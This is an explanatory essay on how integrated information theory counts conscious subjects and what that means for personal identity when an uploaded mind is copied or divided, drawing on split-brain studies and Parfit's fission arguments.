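# Integrated information theory and personal identity when an uploaded mind splits

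## Two questions about a copied mind: how many, and which one is you

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators have been developing since the early 2000s. It includes a rule that determines how many conscious subjects exist in a brain or machine at any given moment. Personal identity is a much older philosophical topic, and its central problem is what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Both are relevant to thought experiments about uploads, which are minds running on artificial hardware that reproduces the organization of a particular brain. If engineers could copy the state of that hardware elsewhere, one upload could become two.

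Suppose that tomorrow technicians will copy the state of an upload named Ana onto two new machines, L and R, and destroy the machine she runs on now. Both new machines will have Ana's memories of her childhood and her opinions about her sister. How many conscious subjects will there be? And which of them, if any, will be Ana?

IIT offers an answer to "how many", but Ana would probably care more about "which one". Even if she knew there would be two subjects tomorrow, she still wouldn't know whether to expect to wake up on L, on R, or not at all.

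### Counting people and following them through time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* names both questions. The population question is how many people there are at one moment, and the persistence question is which of the people who existed at an earlier time still exist at a later one. Philosophers also label the two "synchronic" (at one time) and "diachronic" (across time). Identity is a single relation, being the same thing, whether we count people at one moment or over a stretch of time, and the encyclopedia warns that these labels mislead people into thinking it comes in two kinds.

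Ana's story shows the difference between the two questions. Suppose L and R each host one subject at noon tomorrow. If Ana is the subject on L, the story from today until noon tomorrow contains two people, Ana and a newcomer on R. If she is on neither machine, it contains three, because Ana has died and two newcomers have her memories. In both cases, there are two subjects at noon.

"Same" is also ambiguous in ordinary English. Two things are qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike, as two fresh prints of one photograph are. They are numerically identical when they are one thing under two descriptions. L and R are qualitatively identical when technicians switch them on, but they are still two machines. Ana at forty may be very unlike Ana at six and yet be numerically the same person. Similarly, when people say that someone is "not the same person" after an illness, they mean that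 her character has changed, and they assume that she still exists. The persistence question is about numerical identity, so a perfect match between L's personality and Ana's doesn't settle whether L is Ana.

Asking L doesn't settle which one is Ana either. In everyday life, memory and physical resemblance are good evidence of who is who, but the encyclopedia distinguishes evidence that a later person is you from what makes that person you. A court may rightly rely on fingerprints to identify you, for example, though nobody thinks that having your fingerprints is what makes someone you. In Ana's case, memory is also useless as evidence, because L and R will both sincerely report that they remember being her.

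"Subject" and "person" also mean different things. In IIT, a subject is whatever has an experience at a given moment. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, write that every experience is "for me", but add that this does not imply a separate entity that has the experience, let alone a self with an autobiography. A person is someone who can exist at many times, remember, plan and bear responsibility. The philosopher John Locke, as the encyclopedia quotes him, required that a person be able to "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places".

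Persons may be subjects, but dreamless sleep is one reason not to assume so at the outset. According to Tononi and Boly, the large subject that exists while someone is awake is gone during dreamless sleep, yet most people would say the person is still there in bed.

### What integrated information theory holds

While many scientists who study consciousness start with the brain and look for the activity that accompanies experience, Tononi and his colleagues start with experience itself. They ask which properties every experience must have, and then what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. They test a proposed property by asking whether anyone can coherently conceive of an experience that lacks it.

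In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the current formal statement of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) identify five such properties, which they call axioms. They pair each axiom with a physical requirement, which they call a postulate. Their running example is someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body.

| Property | In the experience | In the physical system |
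| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for the one who has it | The system must take and make a difference within itself |
| Information | It is this specific experience | The system, in its current state, must select one specific cause and effect state |
| Integration | It is one whole: the left side of the room does not appear separately from the right | The system must do this as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts |
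| Exclusion | It has definite limits: it includes the wall in front but not the wall behind the sleeper's head | One definite set of units must do this, neither more nor fewer |
| Composition | It has structure: the body is on the bed, the bed is in the room | Subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, and these can overlap |

Tononi and Boly illustrate the test for integration by asking readers to imagine an experience that contains a flash and a bang as fully separate parts. Readers will imagine either one experience of a flash-with-bang, which is a whole, or two experiences, each of which is a whole. Albantakis and colleagues consider two other candidates, whether every experience must seem to flow in time and whether it must include a sense of self. They decide that neither is essential, because people can conceive of experiences without them and sometimes have such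 experiences in meditation, in dreams or on drugs.

The physical side of the theory is based on cause-effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. The theory applies to a substrate, a set of units such as neurons or circuit elements that can affect one another. A table describes the substrate by giving, for each state the units could be in, the probability of each state they could go into next. An experimenter could in principle fill in the table by putting the units into every possible state and watching what happens.

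From the table and the current state, the theorist can calculate the system integrated information, or φ_s, of any group of units. This is roughly how much of the group's power over its own past and future states disappears when the theorist cuts the group at its weakest point. Many overlapping groups will have some φ_s, but under the exclusion postulate only the one with the highest value is a complex. Each complex supports one subject. The remaining units form other, non-overlapping complexes, most of them tiny. Tononi and Boly expect a waking human brain to contain one very large "main complex", probably in the central and rear parts of the cortex, with the rest of the brain and body amounting to "ontological dust".

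The last step uses the postulate of composition to describe what the complex's experience is like. Each subset of units that has an irreducible cause and effect within the complex contributes a "distinction", and wherever the causes and effects of distinctions overlap there is a "relation". Together these make up the cause-effect structure. A complex of n on-off units can have up to 2^n − 1 distinctions and 2^(2^n − 1) − 1 relations, so four units allow up to 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations. The sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations is Φ (capital phi), the theory's measure of how much consciousness is present.

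IIT's central claim is that the experience is identical to this structure, rather than something further that the structure produces. Albantakis and colleagues mean that every feature of the experience, such as the way space looks spread out, should turn out to be a feature of the structure.

### Why Ana cannot be a program

People usually picture an upload as software on a very powerful computer. If IIT is right, that picture has to go.

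In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analyzed pairs of small systems in which one, a basic stored-program computer, perfectly simulates the other. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports the Φ values for one such pair. A network of four on-off units has a Φ of 391.25 ibits (a unit specific to IIT), while the 117-unit computer that reproduces its output exactly has a Φ of less than 6 ibits.

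The computer scores so badly because its hardware consists of weakly linked modules. The whole therefore has low φ_s, and the exclusion postulate favors smaller groups of units whose φ_s is higher. Tononi and Boly describe the machine as disintegrating into many small modules, each with a trivial cause-effect structure. These structures stay largely the same whatever the machine is simulating, so loading a better model of Ana's brain would not improve the score. They add that the result holds for computers of any size.

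Copying a brain more faithfully doesn't help either, because what matters in IIT is which physical parts act on which. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal dynamics. Even an emulation may not satisfy IIT, since *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that two systems can go through the same sequence of whole-system states and still have different cause-effect structures.

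This verdict depends on IIT being right, and many people reject the theory on this point. Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, so they would count a faithful emulation of Ana as conscious on any hardware. Another objection is the "unfolding argument", which Doerig and colleagues published in 2019 and which Tononi and Boly discuss. A network with feedback loops always has a loop-free counterpart with the same input-output behavior. IIT implies that the looped network may be conscious and that the loop-free one is not. But no behavioral experiment could tell them apart, so Doerig and colleagues argue that the theory is either false or untestable.

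Tononi and Boly reply that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, that consciousness depends on what a system does. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't give us a way to check the verdict on a particular machine, since a computer that emulated Ana would insist that it was conscious either way. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, propose an indirect approach. They would test the theory in healthy adults, whose consciousness nobody doubts, and extrapolate from there with as much confidence as the results justify.

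IIT still allows things other than living tissue to be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) holds that a computer simulating neural activity in extraordinary detail would remain unconscious, but also that consciousness need not have a biological basis. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, two systems with exactly the same cause-effect structure have the same experience under IIT, even if they are made of different materials.

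So Ana needs special hardware whose physical connections reproduce those of her brain. Where one neuron acts on another, one component must act directly on another. Tononi and Boly add that each unit must itself be an integrated whole. Wiring up billions of tiny conventional processors, one for each neuron, might fail this condition, because the analysis that divides the large computer into smaller systems could also divide each processor. Ana's machine meets both conditions by stipulation.

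Nobody can build such a machine, and even ordinary software emulation has a long way to go. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a replica of 139,255 fruit-fly neurons driving a simulated body, but the replica cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Mineault (2026) reviewed a newer and fuller map of the fly's nervous system in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies", since a wiring map leaves out details such as the exact strength of each connection.

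### Four ways to split Ana

The details of a split affect what people want to say about it, so it helps to vary them one at a time.

**Case A** is the split that Ana faces tomorrow. Technicians read the complete state of her machine and write it to L and R, two new machines of the same design, and the process destroys the original. "State" has to include the strengths of the connections as well as the momentary activity, because much of what Ana remembers lies in the connections. L and R start out exactly alike and drift apart as they receive different inputs. Neither contains any of the old hardware, and neither has a better claim to be Ana than the other. Philosophers call this sort of case fission: two people follow one, and each of them stands to the original as a person ordinarily stands to their own later self. (Derek Parfit built a famous argument about survival on it.)

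In **Case B**, Ana's machine keeps running and technicians start one new copy next to it. There are again two machines at the end, but this time their histories differ. Many people will immediately feel that Ana is the one on the original machine and the other is a duplicate. But the duplicate has all of her memories, so if that feeling is correct, it must be because of something other than memory.

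**Case C** involves no copying. Ana's machine has two linked halves that work together, and each could carry her whole psychology alone. Technicians cut the link. Both halves have been running all along, so the reason for favoring the original machine in Case B is no reason to favor one half over the other. The closest medical parallel is surgery that cuts the main connections between the brain's hemispheres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think this leaves two people sharing one organism, while others are skeptical. Ana's case is clearer than the surgical one because each of her halves is complete enough to go on as her.

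**Case D** is the same as Case A, except that R is a conventional digital computer that emulates Ana's brain in software. L and R give the same answers to the same questions, and both claim to be Ana. But according to the result of Findlay and colleagues, R has no experience that matches Ana's, and only L hosts a subject like the one that existed before. If Ana must be a subject, L is the only candidate. If being Ana means having her memories and character, R's claim is as strong as L's, even though R experiences next to nothing.

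## How the exclusion postulate counts subjects at one moment

In IIT, the number of subjects comes from a calculation about the hardware, and the same calculation applies to a brain, an upload or a handful of logic gates. Counting the machines in Ana's four cases doesn't reliably give the number of subjects, since only one of the two machines in Case D ends up hosting a subject like Ana.

### Scoring one group of units

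To count the subjects in Ana's machine at noon today, a theorist needs the state of each unit at noon and the machine's table of probabilities. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate φ_s from these, and Albantakis and colleagues use the same definition in IIT 4.0.

An analyst first picks a candidate, which can be any group of units, and holds everything outside it fixed in its current state. She then looks for the candidate's effect state, which is the next state that is both likely and much likelier than it would be by chance. The cause state is the state one step earlier that the current state most strongly indicates.

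Then she cuts the candidate into parts and checks how much of this survives. To cut a connection, she replaces the signal with noise, so that every input the receiving unit could have got along that connection becomes equally likely. For a given cut, the losses on the effect side and the cause side are:

φ_e(s, θ) = p_e(s′_e | s) × log₂ [ p_e(s′_e | s) / p_e^θ(s′_e | s) ]

φ_c(s, θ) = p_c(s′_c | s) × log₂ [ p_e(s | s′_c) / p_e^θ(s | s′_c) ]

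- s is the candidate's current state, and θ is one particular way of cutting it.
- s′_e is its effect state, and s′_c is its cause state.
- p_e(s′_e | s) is the probability that the candidate goes from its current state into its effect state.
- p_c(s′_c | s) is the probability that it was in its cause state one step ago, given its state now and assuming that all earlier states were equally likely to begin with.
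- p_e(s | s′_c) is the probability that the cause state leads to the current state.
- p_e^θ stands for the same probabilities after the cut.

The φ_s for that cut is the smaller of the two losses, because IIT requires a system both to affect itself and to be affected by itself.

In a simple example, two units copy each other, so each adopts the other's previous state at every step. Both are on now, so both will certainly be on at the next step, and p_e(s′_e | s) is 1. Cutting both connections makes each unit as likely to go off as to stay on, so the chance that both will be on falls to 1/4. The loss is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2. The cause side also gives 2, since both units being on is the only state that could have led to the current one. If the units had never been connected, the cut would have changed nothing. The fraction would have been 1, its logarithm 0, and the pair would have had no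 integrated information.

A cut can remove connections in one direction only. Suppose a camera feeds Ana's machine but gets nothing back from it. If we treat the camera and the machine as one candidate, we can cut the connections from the machine to the camera. This cut changes nothing because no such connections exist, so the candidate's φ_s is 0. The camera is therefore not part of the complex, even though Ana may see through it.

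A large candidate has a huge number of possible cuts, and φ_s is measured across the weakest one. To find it, Marshall and colleagues divide the loss from each cut by the largest loss that such a cut could cause in any system, which they prove equals the number of possible connections it severs. The cut with the lowest ratio is the "minimum partition", and the candidate's φ_s is the actual loss across that cut, before the division. The division is needed because a cut that severs few connections tends to cause a small loss however strong those connections are. In a group of ten units, for example, cutting the inputs to one unit severs up to 9 connections, while cutting the inputs to half the group severs up to 25.

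### Searching for complexes

The theorist now has a score for one candidate. To get a count, she has to compare candidates:

1. Calculate φ_s for every possible group of units.
2. Pick the group with the highest φ_s. This is a complex.
3. Discard every other group that shares even one unit with it.
4. Repeat with the units that remain, until no group has any φ_s.

(If two overlapping groups tie for the highest value, Marshall and colleagues discard both.)

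Step 2 needs a justification. Under the exclusion axiom, an experience has definite limits. This seems to require only that some definite set of units supports the experience, and it doesn't obviously follow that the set must be the one with the highest φ_s. Albantakis and colleagues justify that choice with a "principle of maximal existence", according to which what exists is what exists the most. They offer the principle as a good explanation rather than as something introspection reveals, so someone could accept all five axioms and still question how IIT counts subjects.

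Adding units does not always raise a system's φ_s. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyze, one unit alone has a φ_s of 0.06, that unit with a neighbor has 0.17, and all three together have 0.13. The pair is the complex because its φ_s is the highest.

Marshall and colleagues computed a larger example that needs the full search. It has eight units, A to H. Units A to E form a ring, with a strong connection from each unit to the next. F acts mostly on itself. G and H act mainly on each other and are much noisier than the rest. Weak connections link the three clusters.

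Eight units form 255 possible groups. F alone has the highest φ_s, 0.49, so F is a complex and the theorist discards the 127 other groups that contain it. Among the remaining 127 groups, the whole ring has the highest φ_s, 0.12. Discarding the groups that overlap the ring leaves only G, H and the pair of them, and the pair has the highest φ_s, 0.06. The network therefore contains three complexes and, according to IIT, three subjects.

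The whole ring has the highest φ_s because any smaller part of it has a weak link. A, B, C and D together have a low φ_s, since cutting the inputs to D's end of the chain severs little. Adding E closes the ring, and φ_s rises sharply. Adding G as well introduces a new weak link, and φ_s falls again.

φ_s only determines where a subject's borders lie, so a single unit can have a higher φ_s than a ring of five without being more conscious. Φ measures how much consciousness is inside those borders, and a single unit can contribute at most one distinction to it, while five units can contribute up to 31. A complex also doesn't need a high φ_s in absolute terms. The pair G and H has about an eighth of F's φ_s but is still a complex, because nothing that overlaps it has a higher φ_s.

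The search also has to settle the size of the units and the length of a time step. A theorist could describe a brain by single neurons or by clusters of neurons, and in steps of a millisecond or a tenth of a second. Each description has its own table of probabilities and its own φ_s values. If single neurons respond erratically to the same stimulus while clusters respond reliably, the clusters may well have more power over their own past and future. Albantakis and colleagues hold that units, updates and states must all have a definite grain, and they use the same maximum to determine it. So "at noon" in Ana's case means "during the update that includes noon", however long that update is.

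Nobody can run this search on a brain, because the number of groups doubles with every added unit, and 300 units form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. Marshall and colleagues keep even their eight-unit example to a single grain for simplicity. Ana's φ_s values therefore have to be invented.

### The count in Ana's four cases

All the numbers in this part are hypothetical and serve to illustrate the logic. We assume that no other group of units scores high enough to affect the result.

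Case C is the most instructive, because technicians cut a link inside a single machine. Suppose that before the cut, the whole machine has a φ_s of 10 and each half has a φ_s of 6. The whole has the highest value, so it is a complex. The theorist discards both halves because they share units with it. There is therefore one subject rather than three, even though each half would qualify if it stood alone.

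After the cut, the whole has a φ_s of 0, for the same reason as the two unconnected units above. Each half still has a φ_s of 6. The halves share no units with each other, so both are complexes, and there are two subjects.

A half that was only part of a subject becomes a subject because technicians altered the link between the halves, even though nothing inside either half needs to change. Some critics of IIT find this dependence on surroundings hard to accept.

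Suppose instead that the technicians weaken the link gradually, so that the φ_s of the whole falls from 10 to 9, 8, 7 and lower. There is still one subject at 6.1, but at 5.9 there are two. Although φ_s can decline smoothly, the count has to jump because IIT has no number of subjects between one and two. Marshall and colleagues' examples show the kind of decline this would involve. Four evenly connected units have a φ_s of 0.34. Four units in two tight pairs, with the weakest link running between the pairs, have a φ_s of 0.15.

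The other cases are simpler:

| Case | φ_s before | φ_s after | Subjects before | Subjects after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: two new machines, original destroyed | Ana's machine 10 | L 10, R 10, both together 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B: original keeps running beside a copy | Ana's machine 10 | Original 10, copy 10, both together 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C: link between two halves cut | Whole 10, each half 6 | Whole 0, each half 6 | 1 | 2 |
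| D: one new machine, one conventional computer | Ana's machine 10 | L 10, R as a whole near 0, both together 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table leaves out tiny complexes, such as those in Case D's computer, although strictly speaking IIT counts them as subjects too.

In Case A, L and R may have exactly the same experience for a moment after technicians switch them on. They are still two subjects, because the exclusion postulate removes candidates that share units, and L and R share none. If engineers joined the machines with enough fast two-way connections, the pair might have a higher φ_s than either machine, and the count would drop to one. An ordinary network cable would be unlikely to do this.

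The count also depends on timing. If the technicians destroy Ana's machine a minute before they switch on L and R, the count goes from one to zero to two. If they destroy the machine a minute afterward, the count goes from one to three to two. Under IIT, the count is definite at each moment in both versions.

The procedure gives the theorist a list of complexes for each moment. Each entry gives a set of units, their current state, the cause state and effect state they specify, their φ_s, and their cause-effect structure. In Case A, the list has one entry a minute before the split and two entries a minute after it. No label carries over from the first list to the second, so the theorist can count the subjects at each moment but can't determine from the lists whether L is Ana, R is Ana, or both are new subjects.

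The cause state refers to the past, but it isn't such a label, because she calculates it from the current state and the table of probabilities, treating all earlier states as equally likely. It is the earlier state that the units' current state most strongly indicates, whether or not they were ever in it.

She could add her own rule, for instance that a complex on the same hardware is the same subject. That rule would pick out the original machine in Case B, but it is not part of the search.

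### Brains that surgeons have divided

Case C resembles a surgery for severe epilepsy. To stop seizures from spreading, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of more than 200 million fibers that connects the left and right hemispheres of the brain. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually also controls speech. Deeper connections survive the surgery, so it separates the hemispheres less completely than the cut in Case C separates Ana's halves.

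In 2016, IIT's developers predicted that the main complex may split in split-brain patients. One consciousness, in the hemisphere with access to speech, could describe its experience but would be unaware of another in the opposite hemisphere. They also suggested that the complex might split temporarily in healthy people, such as when someone drives a familiar road on autopilot while absorbed in a conversation.

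De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that after split-brain surgery, information flows much more freely within each hemisphere than between them, so IIT implies two conscious agents. They write that if patients turn out to have only one, the theory may be in serious trouble. The same goes for global neuronal workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. Recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback within sensory areas, would not have this problem, because it allows one mind to have experiences that its brain doesn't integrate.

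The classic evidence for two streams dates from the 1960s and 1970s. When researchers showed a picture or a word only to the right hemisphere, patients often said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could pick out the matching object. De Haan and colleagues describe a patient called Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand when the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but had no idea why he had drawn it.

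In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this picture in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery, showing them stimuli on either side and having them respond with the left hand, the right hand or speech. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare stimuli across the two sides. But they could report that something had appeared, and recognize its location, orientation and identity well above chance, anywhere in the visual field and with any type of response. This held even when the patients were highly confident, which the researchers took as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one perceiver.

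Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Unifying control over the body*, arguing that two separate streams could produce the same behavior in at least three ways. Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. Crude information about location can pass through the midbrain. The hemispheres can also learn to signal to each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, called cross-cueing. An earlier patient, LB, could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger digits. He admitted that he was counting silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

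Reaction times like LB's would help distinguish the explanations, but according to Volz and colleagues, Pinto's team did not report any for the experiments with spoken answers. The two teams also describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues say the patient could give a stimulus's location but not its identity when the responding hemisphere had not seen it, whereas Pinto and colleagues report above-chance recognition of both.

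Volz and colleagues also cite evidence for two streams. In one experiment, patients found a visual target about twice as fast when researchers divided the display between the two sides, while healthy people were no faster. In another, patients remembered two separate sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which healthy people couldn't do. When a patient called JW saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog, but he never drew a hot dog.

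These results are good evidence that the hemispheres process information separately, but it's less clear that they show two conscious subjects. De Haan and colleagues note that many unconscious processes run in parallel even in a healthy brain, so separate processing alone isn't enough to show that there are two subjects.

Pinto, Volz and Hillyard all co-wrote that 2020 review, so their agreement that the evidence is insufficient is more telling than it would be from either camp alone. They do agree on some facts. All the patients tested so far can detect and locate a stimulus anywhere in the visual field. Most can't compare shapes across the midline, but patients can tell whether two line segments on opposite sides would join up. In daily life they behave much as other people do, and they report feeling unchanged.

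The review proposes a more direct test. Researchers would ask a patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, then use brain imaging to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents would be unlikely to keep making the same choice. If the two hemispheres' choices were unrelated, it would be hard to believe that the patient was a single agent.

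De Haan and colleagues also take seriously some stranger answers, such as one and a half first-person perspectives, or two agents who share some of their experiences. Neither is compatible with IIT, because its complexes come in whole numbers and never overlap. Good evidence for partial unity would therefore count against the exclusion postulate more directly than evidence for a single agent would. A defender of IIT could explain a single agent by saying that the surviving connections keep the whole brain's φ_s higher than either hemisphere's.

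### How much connection is enough

Newer work bears on that response. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned patients' brains at rest to see how closely activity in the two hemispheres was coordinated. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that the researchers compared six adult patients with 100 healthy adults. Four of the patients had a completely severed corpus callosum, one had about 62 percent of it left, and another, known as BT, had about 10 percent.

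BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum. Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science* that the surgeon stopped because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimeter of fibers at the back. Six years later, BT's hemispheres were coordinated almost as closely as those of the healthy adults. The same was true of the other patient with a partial cut. In the four patients with complete cuts, the coordination had largely broken down.

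The patients' behavior fits the scans. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared BT with three patients with complete cuts. In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other. BT scored 10 out of 10 in both conditions. Another patient, TJ, scored 26 out of 26 on the same hand but only 4 out of 30 across hands. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand with its own thumb.

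Bekir and colleagues conclude that their patients show no sign of the unity that Pinto's team reported. The touch results support this conclusion, but some of the other tests provide limited evidence. A patient called NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, when guessing would have got about one right. The researchers count this as chance because five trials are too few to rule out luck. They also ended some tasks after a few attempts to spare patients frustration. And they tested the patients with complete cuts within three years of surgery, while Pinto's patients had had many years to learn ways around the damage.

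BT's case is suggestive for IIT. If the number of subjects changes only when the φ_s of the whole falls below that of a part, a small bridge could be enough to preserve a single subject, and losing that last centimeter could matter more than losing everything before it. The bridge is also at the back of the brain, close to where IIT expects the main complex to be. Michael Miller, one of the senior researchers, told Fernandez that the case could be direct evidence that unified consciousness requires only a critical section at the back, though he also listed whether unity is all-or-nothing as an open question.

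But nobody has measured φ_s in these patients, and coordinated activity is a poor substitute for it. Activity in the two hemispheres can rise and fall together because both receive the same signals from elsewhere, even if neither affects the other. φ_s depends on what would happen if the units were put into other states, which a scan of a resting brain doesn't show. Even after a complete cut, the whole brain's φ_s may not be zero. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient who still had some coordinated activity four decades after such surgery and could match shapes across the midline, probably because of connections below the cortex. IIT's prediction of two subjects requires only that the whole brain have a lower φ_s than each hemisphere, and so far the evidence for that is indirect.

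Better experiments could make the number of subjects much clearer. If the imagery test revealed two unrelated sets of choices, neurologists would have a strong reason to count two subjects in that patient. But they would not learn which of the two was the person who had agreed to the operation.

Both hemispheres were parts of that person's brain and shared in that person's earlier life. De Haan and colleagues report that each hemisphere can recognize a photograph of the patient's own face. Patients who report feeling unchanged do so through the hemisphere that can speak, so their reports show only which hemisphere can answer the question. If the right hemisphere has a second subject, it may feel just as unchanged but be unable to say so.

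## Why fission makes trouble for identity

If split-brain surgery does leave two subjects, the patient can't be both of them, because one thing can't be identical to two different things. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how to describe what happens to the original person in such cases.

### From Guy Fawkes to a divided brain

The problem began as an objection to the idea that memory makes people who they are. Williams (1973), in *Problems of the Self*, imagines a man named Charles who wakes up with a new character and no memory of his own past. Everything he claims to remember fits the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. It would be natural to say that Fawkes had come back.

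But if this could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert on the same morning. The brothers can't both be Fawkes, since that would put Fawkes in two places at once and make the brothers one man. Williams calls it vacuous to say that Charles is Fawkes and Robert is merely like him, because we would have no grounds for choosing Charles. It would be better to say that both have become like Fawkes. Charles's relation to Fawkes is the same whether or not Robert changes, so Williams thinks that even if Charles changes alone, we should say only that he has become like Fawkes. He concludes that nobody can be Fawkes without having Fawkes's body.

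This is fairly easy to accept about Charles, whose memories are unexplained. In *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, Wiggins (1967) described two rivals with a much better claim to be the original person. He started from Sydney Shoemaker's thought experiment, in which a surgeon's assistant mistakenly puts Brown's brain into Robinson's head. The patient who wakes up recognizes Brown's wife and describes Brown's life as his own, and many people would say that he is Brown. Wiggins then imagined splitting Brown's brain and housing the halves in two bodies. Brown I and Brown II both claim to remember Brown's life, and we can't dismiss this as clairvoyance, because each has part of Brown's brain. But from then on they have separate experiences and talk to each other as any two people do.

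In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) asks what would happen to a person who divides. People have survived the destruction of half their brain, and he expects most of us to agree that someone could survive a brain transplant. So it seems that someone could survive if surgeons transplanted half of the brain and destroyed the other half. If either half alone would be enough, it is hard to see how the person could fail to survive when both transplants succeed.

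Applied to Ana, the argument goes like this:

1. If technicians started only L, the person on L would be Ana.
2. If they started only R, the person on R would be Ana.
3. Starting one machine makes no difference to whether the person on the other is Ana.
4. So if they start both, L is Ana and R is Ana.
5. Identity is symmetric, so if L is Ana, then Ana is L. It is also transitive, so if L is Ana and Ana is R, then L is R.
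6. But L and R are two people.

At least one of these claims must be false. Saying that L and R are each psychologically continuous with Ana doesn't resolve the conflict, because continuity and identity have different logical properties. Parfit (1993) points out that psychological continuity is transitive only in one direction in time. Descent is similar, since two sisters descend from one mother but neither descends from the other.

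The first two claims are open to doubt in Case A, where nothing of the old machine survives and Williams would say that L is only a copy. They are harder to doubt in Case C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some epilepsy patients have had an entire hemisphere removed, and we ordinarily think these patients survived the surgery. Ana would be like them if technicians permanently switched off her right half and left the other half running.

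### Four answers and what they cost

Ana could be L alone, R alone, neither of them or both.

Whatever we might cite in favor of choosing L is also true of R, and vice versa. Someone who believes in souls could reply that Ana's soul went to one machine. This is a version of what Parfit (1987), in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, calls the Ego Theory, on which a person's survival is the survival of a particular subject of experiences. But nobody could find out where the soul had gone, since L and R would both sincerely claim to be Ana. IIT doesn't include a soul that we could track either, because it doesn't posit an experiencer separate from the experience.

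Saying that Ana is neither L nor R treats the two alike. But if she would have survived as L alone, this view implies that she dies because R's start-up went well, which would give a selfish Ana a reason to sabotage R. Parfit compares people who regard division as death to a man who hears that a drug could double his years of life and regards taking it as death. Division would also give Ana extra years, though they would run side by side. The comparison makes it hard to believe both that Ana is neither L nor R and that this is as bad for her as dying. It doesn't prove that she survives, since L and R could live those years without being her. Parfit went on to argue that identity is not what matters.

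He also questioned whether there has to be an answer. We can know everything that happened in 1066 and still have no fact that settles whether England was the same nation afterward. Perhaps the question "Is L Ana?" has no answer either. Most people find this much harder to accept about themselves than about a nation.

That leaves "both". Taken at face value it implies that L is R, so its defenders have to reinterpret it. One option is to say that L and R are two people who together make up a third, Ana, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown. Parfit, who credits the objection to Michael Woods, asks what we should say if the two fought a duel. Would there be three people fighting? If one died, would it be a murder and also a suicide? IIT gives a further reason for doubt, at least if Ana is supposed to be a subject. L and R together have a φ_s of 0 in Case A, so there is no third subject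 made up of the two. (David Lewis defended a different version, on which two people shared Ana's life all along.)

### One person with a divided mind

Another way to defend "both" is to deny that L and R are two people. Perhaps Ana is now one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit constructed an example in favor of this reply.

Parfit imagines that he can disconnect his hemispheres at will. Near the end of a mathematics exam he sees two ways to tackle the last problem, so he divides his mind and works on one calculation with each hand. In each stream of consciousness he can see the other hand writing, but he isn't aware of doing the other calculation. Then he reunites his mind and remembers working out both, each without awareness of the other. It seems right to say that one person took the exam. He concludes that a mental history can be like a river that divides around islands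 and need not be like a canal with a single channel.

However, he doesn't think the reply works for the transplant case. The exam seems to involve one person because the division is brief and there is only one body. The two people who wake up after the transplants could live far apart and not recognize each other if they met. Even so, in 1971 he called the divided mind the least unsatisfactory description for anyone who insists that survival requires identity. By 1987 he preferred to say that he would be neither of the resulting people.

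IIT counts L and R as two subjects, so the divided-mind reply is incompatible with IIT if it is a claim about subjects. The exam raises the same problem. If disconnecting the hemispheres lowers the φ_s of the whole brain below that of each hemisphere, the number of subjects goes from one to two and back to one during the exam.

One person might include two subjects in IIT's sense, so this doesn't show that two people took the exam. Parfit considers this possibility for real split-brain patients, whom he regards as single people with two streams of consciousness. An Ego theorist explains the unity of a stream by saying that one subject has all its experiences, so she would have to say that one patient contains two subjects. Parfit objects that once subjects are not the same thing as persons, we no longer have much reason to believe in subjects. But a supporter of IIT does have a reason, because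 she identifies subjects by comparing φ_s values, without assuming that they are persons.

So she can say that Ana is one person who includes two subjects after the split. In Case C this is fairly natural, at least if the technicians might restore the link next week. In Case A it has odd results. Ana could be asleep on L and awake on R. If L made a promise after the split and broke it, R would have broken it too, without ever having heard of it. And no subject would ever have all of Ana's experiences at once, so it is unclear what we gain by calling her a single person.

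### Does the original have a better claim?

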